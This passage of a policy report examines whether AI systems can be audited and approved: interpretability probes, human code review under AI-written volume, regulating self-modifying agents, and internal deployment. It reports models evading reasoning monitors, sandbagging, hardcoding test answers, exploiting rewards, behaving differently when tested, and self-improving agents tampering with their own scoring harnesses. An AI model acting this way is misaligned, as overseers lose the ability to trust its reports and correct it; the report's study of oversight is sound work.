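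Models also differ in how well they can control what they write. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, which nobody knew when Google released it because the relevant test didn't exist yet. The commentator Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, interprets Google's report as showing that Argon can often defeat a monitor that reads its reasoning, but that doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. If so, the reasoning is most trustworthy on hard tasks, where the model depends on it most. This is somewhat reassuring, since many of the worst things a model could do are also hard.

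### Something else to read

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a network, and their methods might eventually give auditors a substitute for source code. One of the simplest methods is a probe. A researcher records the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers, during honest and dishonest answers, then finds a weighted sum of the numbers that separates the two. The researcher can then calculate the same sum for a new answer. Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the activity into many "features", each tending to appear with a particular subject or kind of text.

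These tools can provide clues. In the sandbagging game, a probe correctly flagged one of the underperforming models. In AuditBench, one group of models had a hidden hostility to AI regulation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features about government and regulation led the agent to ask the right questions. But with two of the black-box tools, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16. The probe in the sandbagging game also raised false alarms, partly because of the double negatives, and the auditors struggled to decide when to trust its results.

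Auditors sometimes miss clues that their tools reveal. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A probe or a feature gives the auditor something to investigate, but somebody still has to think of the right explanation.

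The engineer who reads the braking controller's code can match every block to a requirement and so know that the program contains nothing else. No interpretability tool yet lets an auditor check a network's features this completely. The tools may find a hidden loyalty, but an auditor can't yet use them to rule out that a network would favour a foreign government.

For now, interpretability may help auditors more by making their tests more reliable than by letting them read a model's internals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they made it behave during a test as it did with real users. The method requires white-box access, and the result is a better argument for granting that access than anything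 in AuditBench. But Hua and colleagues could check that the adjustment had worked because they had trained the model and knew how it behaved outside tests. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would have to compare the adjusted results with records of real use, and those records may not exist for the rare, dangerous situations that matter most.

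## Can human reviewers keep up?

People can still read the code that trains a model and the scaffold around it. Much of what an auditor or a licensing agency could verify depends on somebody at the company reading that code. Bodkin and colleagues think AI will write more code than people can get through long before it writes code that experts can't understand. If they are right, a regulator that waited until experts couldn't understand the code would act too late.

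### Eight times as much code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI's president put the AI-written share of its code at 80%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*, and Google's chief executive said 75% of the company's new code came from AI.

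These shares depend on what a company counts. Anthropic counts lines that reached production and it can trace to Claude, while its leaders' estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experiments. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that even 90% would be less impressive than it sounds, because engineers' productivity would rise by much less.

Anthropic says the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a July note, METR (2026) suggests that AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function, and that some of the new code is barely useful. Even if every line were as good as before, the gain would be smaller than eightfold. In METR's simplest model, researchers used to spend half their time coding, so multiplying their code by 8 multiplies their output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.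 But someone who has to review all the code must still read eight times as many lines, however useful they are.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August, up from less than one before June. People still steer much of this work. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. But OpenAI published no figure for how much of the code anyone had read, and Bodkin and colleagues point out that a researcher can correct an agent after looking only at its results.

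Some staff say they have stopped reading the code. Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more, also wrote that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work that models drive. A colleague who posts as roon wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask another copy of the Astra model to read what the first one produced, and that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and that nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of the program. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. People who sell AI have some reason to make it sound capable, but admitting that nobody reads the code is an unlikely way to promote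 it.

### A day's reading

Anthropic says human code review has become a new bottleneck. Suppose, for example, that an engineer merged 500 lines a day in 2024 and a colleague reads 300 lines an hour. Reading a day's code would take the colleague an hour and 40 minutes. If the engineer now merges eight times as much, or 4,000 lines a day, the reading would take 13 hours and 20 minutes. Each engineer would then need more than one full-time reader who wrote no code.

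Both starting figures are illustrative. If half the lines were padding or machine-generated files that a reader could skip, the rest would still take 6 hours and 40 minutes to read. But 300 lines an hour is fast. Someone who took three 40-hour weeks to check the 10,000-line braking controller against its specification would be reading about 83 lines an hour, and at that rate would need 48 hours to check one day's output.

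An engineer who can spare four hours a day for review can read 1,200 lines. Reading everything therefore becomes impossible once each colleague produces more than 2.4 times the 2024 amount, well below the eightfold increase. METR's discount for verbose and barely useful code would bring Anthropic below 2.4 times only if it removed more than two-thirds of the lines.

### Reviews in open-source projects

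The best public data on what reviewers do under this pressure come from open-source software, where anyone can see the reviews. Bodkin and colleagues examined AI projects from 224 organisations, with 54,000 to 162,000 accepted changes in each quarter they studied. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. A change counted as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

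| Source of the change | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no AI use detected | 77% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Ordinary accounts, AI use detected | None detected | 71% | None detected | 1.44 |
| "Fleet" accounts, which merged 300 or more changes in a quarter | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.80 |

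People were about as likely as before to review a change with no detected AI use, but they left less than half as many comments per thousand lines. For changes where Bodkin and colleagues detected AI use, the comment rate was 36% of its early-2024 level. The fall was similar in the 332 projects that were active throughout, so new projects with lax habits joining the data can't be the only cause. Those new projects do partly explain the drop in reviews of changes from fleet accounts, because people still reviewed 44% of fleet changes in the 332 projects in June.

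By a rough estimate from the totals, the comment rate fell mainly because changes got longer, and partly because reviewers wrote fewer comments on each one. In early 2024, a reviewed change averaged about 366 lines and 1.45 comments. By June 2026, a change with no detected AI use averaged about 603 lines, an increase of about 65%, and 1.10 comments, a decrease of about a quarter. Changes with detected AI use averaged 772 lines but drew almost the same number of comments, 1.11 each. Reviewers seem to leave roughly the same number of comments on a change, however long it is.

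That pattern fits the claim about quantity, but the same data also give a reason to doubt it. The median regular contributor submitted 6,260 lines in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,720 in the second quarter of 2026. Over 65 working days, that is a rise from about 96 lines a day to 273, which a colleague reading 300 lines an hour could finish in under an hour. Many contributors and reviewers have other jobs, and a few people may do most of the reviewing, so they may not have an hour to spare. Still, these reviewers face far fewer than 4,000 lines a day. If they are reading less carefully anyway, hiring more reviewers might not solve the problem.

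### What a comment measures

Comments are a weak measure of attention. A reviewer may leave none because they read every line and found nothing wrong, or because they approved the change without opening it. Better code also needs fewer comments, and a reviewer may raise a problem in conversation or find that an AI reviewer has already raised it. Only 20–26% of changes from ordinary accounts received any comment on specific lines, so a minority of reviews determines the average. Bodkin and colleagues also counted generated files as code, and a single large generated file lowers the comment rate even if attention hasn't changed. The steady review rate is no better as evidence, because one click on "approve" counts as a review.

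The comparison between changes with and without AI is also imprecise, because the two groups are not cleanly separated. Bodkin and colleagues detected AI use from traces such as a signature that some tools add to a change. OpenAI's Codex command-line tool leaves none by default, so the "no AI use detected" group almost certainly contains AI-written code. This may be why that group's comment rate fell towards the other group's.

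The study doesn't show what happens inside Anthropic or OpenAI. Open-source maintainers often review strangers' work, while engineers at a laboratory mostly review the work of colleagues whose habits they know, and may have stronger models to help them. Laboratory engineers also produce far more code and work under more commercial pressure. Human attention could have declined either more or less at the laboratories than in open source. Bodkin and colleagues also didn't measure whether the thinner reviews let more bugs through.

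*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend for changes written by coding agents in public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the accepted changes had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes.

But in 40.1% of cases, only the developer who had invoked the agent examined the change. The equivalent figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agents' code therefore gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Regulators have long faced a similar choice, and for many purposes aviation and gambling rules call for someone other than the author. A developer who directs an agent probably falls somewhere between author and independent reviewer, since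 they didn't write the code but do want it to pass.

Surveys suggest that programmers still review AI-generated code but understand it less well. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8% of respondents said they always or often verify AI-generated code, yet 64.2% named reduced understanding of that code as a problem. One interviewee who had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology could verify how it behaved but not the underlying code. Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14% said their organisation had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI code.

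A company that sells AI code review sponsored that survey, so it had an interest in the answers. New Relic, which sells software for monitoring programs after release, had a similar interest in its own survey. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) reports that most teams in New Relic's survey said they often ship AI-generated code without checking it line by line, and that production incidents had risen over the past year. The surveys don't necessarily conflict, because many people would call a quick look and a passing test "verification".

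### Who will be able to find the bug

The reading-time calculation holds only if the reader is competent. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether developers gain that competence when they work with AI. They gave 52 developers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' programming experience, up to 35 minutes for two tasks using a Python library none of them had used before. A random half could ask a chat assistant that could write the complete solution, and the other half worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help.

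The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in a hundred. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster on average, though four people in the other group ran out of time on the second task.

The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. For a reviewer, debugging is the worse skill to lose. Someone who can follow code but is poor at spotting errors could describe the braking controller's timer accurately and still miss that it counts in the wrong unit.

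Scores also varied with how the developers used the assistant. Four had it write everything and finished fastest, averaging 19.5 minutes, but scored 39%. Two others also had it write the code but then asked it questions until they understood the result. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may simply have learned more. But the results suggest that a few extra minutes of questions can preserve understanding, provided developers have a reason to ask them.

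The experiment measured how people learn an unfamiliar library in one sitting, which differs from reviewing a system they know well. It also used a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, because people can get an answer without thinking through the question. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a later study of coding agents, concludes that they improve productivity but harm understanding. Engineers may also use AI in examinations meant to be unaided, such as comprehension audits. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, about 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and the main experiment relied on screen recordings to prevent this.

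The quantity of code is hard to separate from the difficulty of reviewing it. Yang and colleagues' test on private code showed how often a reviewer needs to know the wider system to judge a change. As a codebase grows faster than anyone can learn it, each new change becomes harder to judge, even if the change itself is simple. The extra code can let AI escape human oversight this way, so Bodkin and colleagues are probably right that AI doesn't have to write anything brilliant to do so.

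### Reading less of it, more carefully

Addy Osmani, a software engineer, used to advise people to review every line of AI-generated code. In *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026), he says instead that an AI system can do much of the reviewing, with people joining in on sensitive changes, but that every change still needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it. The Claude Code team similarly uses layers of automated checks, AI reviewers, and human approval that depends on the risk, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026). The aim is to cut reviewing time without causing more failures.

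Much of the new code probably isn't worth a careful human reading. Anthropic's staff use Claude for exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup that nobody would otherwise have done. METR allows that AI may speed up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, in which case the risky part would have grown by less than eightfold. Aviation already sorts software by how serious a failure would be, using the levels in DO-178C.

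Suppose 5% of the 4,000 lines, or 200, are critical. A person can read those in 40 minutes. Reading a random 5% of the other 3,800 lines takes another 38 minutes. The total is 78 minutes, less than it took to read all 500 lines in 2024.

The weak point is the sorting. If 20 critical lines per engineer are put in the low-risk pile each day, the random sample will contain one of them on average. In a company with 100 engineers, reviewers would find about 100 misplaced lines a day and soon learn that the sorting was bad, but the other 1,900 would go through unread each day until someone fixed it. Like comprehension audits, random sampling can expose a general problem but will probably miss a single dangerous change.

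Sorting changes is also harder for an AI developer than for an aircraft maker, whose engineers work out the worst effect a failure could have before anyone writes the program. In code that trains a model, a line that looks minor can matter a lot. In Google's training run, a model learned to hide its shortcuts because a penalty applied to the wrong text. An automated sorter that judged changes by their size or location could easily have classed the change that caused this as routine.

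The FAA's record offers less support for sampling than it appears to, because its reviewers sampled work that the manufacturer's own staff had already reviewed. At a laboratory where AI both writes and reviews the code, the sample may be the only part that any person reads. AI reviewers still miss many bugs, and a person who relies on an AI summary of a change is not checking the code itself.

On balance, the evidence supports the claim that there is too much code for people to review, if "review" means reading every line. Some teams at the leading developers have already stopped doing this, and no one could plausibly read fast enough to resume it. But the evidence doesn't show that human review as a whole has failed. People still formally review most changes in open-source projects, and triage would leave reviewers enough time for the dangerous parts if companies could reliably identify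 them.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether the dangerous parts get that attention. Bodkin and colleagues found no frontier developer that publishes any measure of how well its staff understand what AI has written. A legal duty to have a human approve each change would not help much, since staff could click "approve" without reading the code. A regulator would learn more by asking for the list of code that a person must read, the rule used to compile it, and how long people spent reading. It could also have someone plant faults in changes awaiting approval and count how many the reviewers catch.

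## Does an approval survive a system that changes itself?

The maker of a braking controller changes it rarely and must tell the approval authority about every modification. An AI agent may change several times a day, and sometimes the agent itself writes the change. A self-modifying system changes its own code, scaffold or weights without a person writing each change. By the time a regulator approves such a system, the approved version may no longer be running.

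### When a change needs a new approval

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, sets out the test. A change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Anyone else who makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. In the new assessment, the EU's general guide to product rules lets providers skip tests on aspects that the change didn't affect.

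One of CERRE's examples is a retailer's tool for ranking job applicants. If the personnel department gives it performance reviews so that it can also assess staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses video, the change is probably substantial. A change is harder to classify if the department retrains the tool on the past year's applications or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, or if the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one. Any of these could change who gets an interview. CERRE wants the European Commission to publish examples of changes that are substantial and changes that are not.

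The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial. *Update Opacity* (2026) calls this an allowed "update envelope", with the expected shifts in performance defined beforehand. A provider might plan to retrain the applicant tool every month, as long as its accuracy stays above one figure and the gap between men and women stays below another.

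The scope of the exception is unclear because, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the Commission has not said whether a system's drift counts as "foreseen" if it stays within known bounds but takes an unpredictable path. Self-modifying agents raise this question because a developer may know which files the agent can edit and which tests it must pass, but not what it will write. Providers also have a reason to define the bounds as widely as an assessor will accept, and for most high-risk uses they assess their own systems.

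The FDA can similarly approve future changes to AI medical devices in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. It issued its final guidance on these plans in August 2025. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the modifications it intends to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Some modifications still need a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). For example, the maker of a program that looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner and commit to a minimum detection rate on a fixed set of scans. The maker couldn't use that plan to retrain the program to look for tumours.

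*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) argues that medical agents that keep changing will depend on such plans, because regulators designed approval for "a frozen artifact". The plans suit a product with one job and an agreed measure of success. A general-purpose agent has neither, so its developer would struggle to list the changes worth planning for or to say what each change must not make worse.

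Illinois leaves the question to the developer's own framework, and the developer doesn't need anyone's permission to release a substantially modified system. According to the law firm Hunton's summary of the Act, the developer must publish a new transparency report before or at the same time as the release.

A developer's criteria could also miss a gradual change. Suppose a change counts as substantial only if it makes the model at least 10% better at some dangerous task. If the developer compared each version only with the one before, nine successive 5% improvements would not count, though together they would make the model 55% better (1.05^9 ≈ 1.55). The European test, as written, avoids this problem because it compares the system with the one in the original assessment. Any law that relies on developers' own criteria should require the same comparison.

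### Nine versions behind

If a review takes *T* days and the developer makes a material change every *D* days, the system changes *T*/*D* times during the review. With 90-day reviews and a change every ten days, a reviewer who starts on version 1 approves it on the day version 10 comes out, when the approved version is already nine versions behind. If the reviewer then starts on version 10, the latest approved version will be 17 versions behind on the day before that review ends.

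Hiring more reviewers doesn't reduce the lag. If nine teams each reviewed a different version, an approval would come out every ten days, but each approval would still be nine versions behind. The lag shrinks only if each review gets faster or the system changes less often.

Some systems already change far more often than every ten days. Cursor, which makes programming software, updates the weights of its Composer model from users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. At that rate, it would release 432 versions during a 90-day review and about five during a one-day review.

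A regulator has four ways to respond.

| Policy | What the regulator approves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hold each change until someone has reviewed it | Every version | Delay, including for repairs |
| Approve a range of changes in advance | Limits on what may change and by how much | Somebody has to foresee the changes |
| Approve the process of change | The tests and rules that admit a new version | A flaw in the tests affects every later version |
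| Accept unreviewed versions | Only the versions that reviewers happen to examine | People discover the harm after it happens |

Holding changes for approval slows development more when a system helps to build its own successor. The developer of an ordinary product could still release a version every ten days, each 90 days late, if enough teams worked in parallel. But if each version must have approval before it can work on the next, a generation takes 100 days instead of ten, and the developer gets through three or four a year instead of 36. People who fear rapid self-improvement might consider that an advantage.

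Cursor updates its model through the kind of process a regulator could approve once, instead of approving each new version, though no regulator is involved. An automated pipeline adjusts the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the new version if it finds no significant regression. People chose the tests and can change them. A regulator that approved such a pipeline would rely on the tests continuing to measure the right things.

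### What changes itself in late 2026

Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds exist, and researchers have studied them since at least 2025. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for an agent built on a language model, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues used a test instead.

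The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, a fixed program picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent reads the records of its own attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting agent then tries to solve programming problems, and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second benchmark. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and ways to check their own work, while the underlying model stayed the same.

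In this experiment, people wrote the selection program, which the agents couldn't alter, confined the agents to an isolated environment with time limits, and kept every version for later inspection. They did not approve each edit. A run took about two weeks and produced a new agent roughly every four hours. At that rate, a 90-day review of one agent would have ended after more than 500 new ones had been produced.

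There are also models whose weights change after release, such as Cursor's Composer. Composer doesn't choose its own training, and no person writes each change to its weights. People design the reward, the score that training pushes the model to increase, and fix it when the model finds a way to exploit it. Composer learned to issue a broken command when it was likely to fail a task, because the training pipeline used to discard such attempts instead of counting them as failures. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions, since it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed this by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward.

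The third kind of self-change, in which AI systems build a successor without people directing the work, had not arrived by June 2026, according to Anthropic. Two months later, a person still supervised and approved the result even when the company's models led the work. Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's research institute, predicts in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that an AI system will more likely than not be able to make a better version of itself entirely on its own by the end of 2028. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, however, Anthropic considers it most likely that people will keep control of model research while AI speeds up the engineering.

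There is little evidence that current systems get better at improving themselves. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that described their systems as recursively self-improving. Only 22% evaluated two or more complete reruns, so many of the others may have reported a lucky run. To test whether the improver has improved, researchers can give an early and a late version of it the same starting program and the same budget, then compare what each produces. Four of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver ran this test.

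The lack of evidence is some reason to doubt that an explosive acceleration has already begun. But it doesn't help a regulator much with approvals, because an agent that has changed 80 times is a different product even if it never got better at changing itself.

### Frozen weights, moving scaffold

Some rules and company policies call for a new assessment when the developer retrains the model. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) that this leaves a gap, because an agent with frozen weights can still rewrite its tools, tests and instructions. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop, since better tools let the same hands do more, up to a point.

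In their mathematical argument, a score measures the quality of the agent's work on a scale from 0 to 1, and each round of changes raises it. If the score starts at *V*₀, all the later gains together can't exceed 1 − *V*₀, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. An agent that starts at 0.2 can gain at most 0.8. A frozen model may have a lower ceiling than 1, but the agent can still change a great deal before reaching it. Frozen weights therefore guarantee an eventual limit, but they are little help in predicting how the agent will behave on the way there.

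This assumes that rewriting the scaffold can let the agent find solutions it couldn't find before, which Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call a hypothesis. They propose to test it by holding a model fixed, adding abilities to its scaffold one at a time and counting the tasks the agent can solve at all, but they haven't run the experiment. In 401 real programming sessions, they found that the amount of changed code fell from one revision to the next. Programmers working before AI tools showed the same pattern, so the cause is unclear from these data.

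The Darwin Gödel Machine offers a partial test. Its success rate on SWE-bench rose by 30 percentage points while the underlying model stayed the same, so a digital fingerprint of the model's weights would have matched from the first round to the last. The agents may have gained new abilities or just become more reliable at using old ones, but a regulator would want to know about either.

Regulators therefore need a fingerprint of the scaffold too, and rules that apply when it changes. CERRE lists new tools, revised prompts and changes to an agent's scaffold among the modifications that could affect compliance in Europe. The Illinois Act is less clear. It requires new disclosures for a substantially modified "frontier model". The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill defined a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including any later fine-tuning, so a developer could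 plausibly argue that a new scaffold doesn't modify the model.

### When the agent can edit its own scorekeeping

Approving the process of change works only if the system can't alter the process. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) checked this in the published records of five systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. They looked for changes that made a version appear better without making it more capable, or that broke a rule about what the system could access or had to record. Such a change might affect how the system runs a task, measures the result, chooses between versions or stores the scores.

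They found tampering in all five. The share of rounds with tampering ranged from 18.3% to 84.6%, and was 63.1% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. ScientistOne, one of the five, doesn't rewrite its own scaffold, but its agents edit the workspace where they do their research.

These rates are rough because an AI model did the auditing. When Wang and colleagues first tested it on changes they had planted, it found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If a round contained ten such harmless edits and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.937^10, or about 48%. The planted harmless edits closely resembled tampering, though, so ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms. The researchers also checked a sample of the auditor's findings by hand.

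How long the changes last matters more than exactly how often they occur. In the two systems run for 80 to 100 rounds, the best agent at the end still contained some tampering from the first ten rounds. These final agents had an average of 3.5 instances of tampering in one system and 5.2 in the other. A reviewer who compared each version only with the one before it would have had only one chance to notice each instance.

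Zhang, Hu and colleagues had reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The two findings are compatible, because Wang and colleagues judged edits by their effects, regardless of whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. An agent that changes code and keeps whatever raises its score can accidentally end up with scoring code that overstates its performance. The tampering doesn't show that the reported improvements were false, but a regulator couldn't rely on scores that the agent had any way to influence. An outside body would have to keep the tests and the records on machines the agent cannot write to.

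### Old passes and new conditions

Test results can go out of date even when the testing is honest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied programs that had to check a user's permission before acting. Language models repeatedly edited the programs to make them cheaper to run. Some edits saved money by storing the user's permission and checking it again only when the user's access token changed. This was safe at first, and the edited programs passed every test.

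The researchers then changed the service around the programs so that a user's permission could depend on a grant from someone else, who might withdraw it without changing the token. A program that relied on its memory would keep acting for a user who had lost permission. The original program remained correct because it checked every time.

In 22 of the experiment's 48 runs, a system that chose between programs by their old scores kept an unsafe one. In each of those runs, the archive already contained a correct program. When the researchers retested the stored programs under the new conditions, the system chose a program that passed in all 48 runs. Even with this continued retesting, separate tests that the system had never used found three unsafe programs, so the new tests also had gaps.

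All 22 failures came from runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the edits, whereas programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often refused permitted requests. The tasks were small and artificial, so the proportions may not carry over to a commercial agent, but the mechanism probably does, because any system that selects by stored scores can keep using a result after the reason for it has disappeared.

A second experiment tested what happens when every available version fails. Many systems keep the current program if all the proposed replacements are worse or equally bad. In each of 14 cases where the current program and both replacements had failed, this rule left the unsafe program running, while going back to the original restored safety. An approval of a process therefore has to specify what runs after a failure, including when the system must stop.

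Safe rules didn't remove the benefits of self-improvement. When the researchers tested fully before each change, or went back to an earlier version only if it passed current tests, the final programs were all correct and cost over 43% less to run, not counting the cost of testing.

European law could fail to cover this kind of failure, because a substantial modification is a change to the AI system, and here the change was in the system's surroundings. CERRE gives a similar example from a hospital, where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. If the vendor recalibrates the first program under an approved plan, the second may start missing patients in danger, even though its own code is unchanged. Providers in Europe must monitor their systems after sale, which might reveal the problem, but an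 approval would be safer if it lapsed whenever a condition it depended on changed.

Failures can also pass from one version to the next. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno, who gave a self-improving system a contaminated set of practice tasks. The system then instructed its coding agent to skip a security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks. Further rounds on clean practice tasks did not fix this, because the system had already stored the instruction.

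### Changes that nobody outside can see

Many of the proposals and laws take effect when a company releases a model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why this misses some of the most important uses, which happen inside the company. There, a model may run with fewer safeguards, change the company's code and start training runs. Staff can retrain it, connect it to other systems or split it into several variants without keeping the fixed versions that customers expect. It also gets no complaints from customers or tests by outside researchers.

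Work on a successor also happens inside the company. If a regulator first examines a model on the day of its release, dozens of internal versions may already have helped build it, and any of them could have caused harm or introduced a fault that persists in the released model.

Under S. 2938, the Senate bill that would require developers to take part in federal tests, a model counts as deployed only when it leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore use an untested model internally for years without breaking the ban on deployment. The government could ask for the model's code and weights, but it would first have to know the model existed.

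According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is an open question whether the EU AI Act covers internal use. Kwon and Casper think it often does, because a company can put a system into service "for own use" and because the Act's exemption for scientific research shouldn't extend to commercial model development. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places the model on the market. They argue that a model built into a system in use should count as on the market, but this reading is untested.

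California, New York and Illinois require large developers to explain how they manage the risks of internal use and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments, normally every three months. None of these states defines the "extensive" internal use that requires a review beforehand. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be far more capable, yet the company need not have disclosed anything if it judged each change too small to matter. If a system changes materially every ten days, a quarterly summary covers nine changes, and officials don't get the underlying test data they would need to check it.

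Licences for training or development, as in ControlAI's scheme and the Sanders–Casar bill, would partly close this gap because they apply before release, unlike rules based on deployment. But a licence to begin a training run can't describe everything the model will become afterwards. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it arrives. An AI inspectorate would need similar access to a company's internal versions, and a record of which versions staff were using and what each could change.

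### Watching, undoing and slowing down

Supporters of continuous monitoring would replace occasional reviews with constant review. Cursor's staff were already tracking how often Composer edited code, which is how they caught it asking too many questions. Catching a change this way depends on someone having chosen to measure what changed.

Rapid change also limits what monitoring can show. The customer-records agent handles 20,000 requests a day, so a version that lasts ten days handles 200,000. If someone checks them all and finds no wrongful deletion, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about one in 67,000. A version that lasts five hours handles fewer than 4,200, so the same check with the same result would only put the rate below about one in 1,400. The developer can't simply add the versions' records together if each version might behave differently.

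Logging each change makes it possible to find which one caused a problem and reverse it. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) proposes this for agents that assess credit applications. The agent may change only its harness, and each change becomes a numbered version with its own tests and records. An examiner could compare these versions with the changes planned in the original assessment. The paper notes that American bank regulators have no template for supervising such agents and have not endorsed its design.

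Restoring last week's program doesn't recover a leaked file or compensate someone wrongly refused a loan. The restored program may also no longer be safe under current conditions, as in the permission experiment.

Some approvals can survive almost any change to the agent. The coded block on the delete command keeps working however the agent rewrites its own scaffold or weights, as long as the agent can't alter or bypass the block. The reviewer has to recheck it only when the company changes the surrounding software. But no simple block can prevent harms such as bad advice or sabotaged research.

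For those, the remaining option is to slow the changes. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to Scientific American. A regulator could set a milder limit by requiring that *D* be at least as long as *T*, so that no material change takes effect until the last one has been reviewed. Developers would then have a reason to make their systems quicker to review.

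A strict limit on pace would also delay repairs, and leaving a known security hole open for 90 days could be more dangerous than installing an unreviewed patch. The rule would need an exception for urgent fixes, preferably a narrow one that lets developers remove an ability or return to a version that passes current tests, and requires a full review soon afterwards. Companies would be tempted to ignore the limit to keep up with competitors, and changes to internal systems are easy to hide. A government could enforce the limit only if it had inspectors inside the companies, or records of computing power and software versions that the companies couldn't alter.

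## Are there enough independent experts?

Inspectors inside the companies would need to know how developers build frontier models, which is easiest to learn at a frontier developer. Britain, the EU and the United States have nevertheless hired their own testers. Of the three groups, Britain's has the most money and the EU's has the most legal power. The American testers work closest to most of the leading developers but have little money or legal power.

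### The government testers

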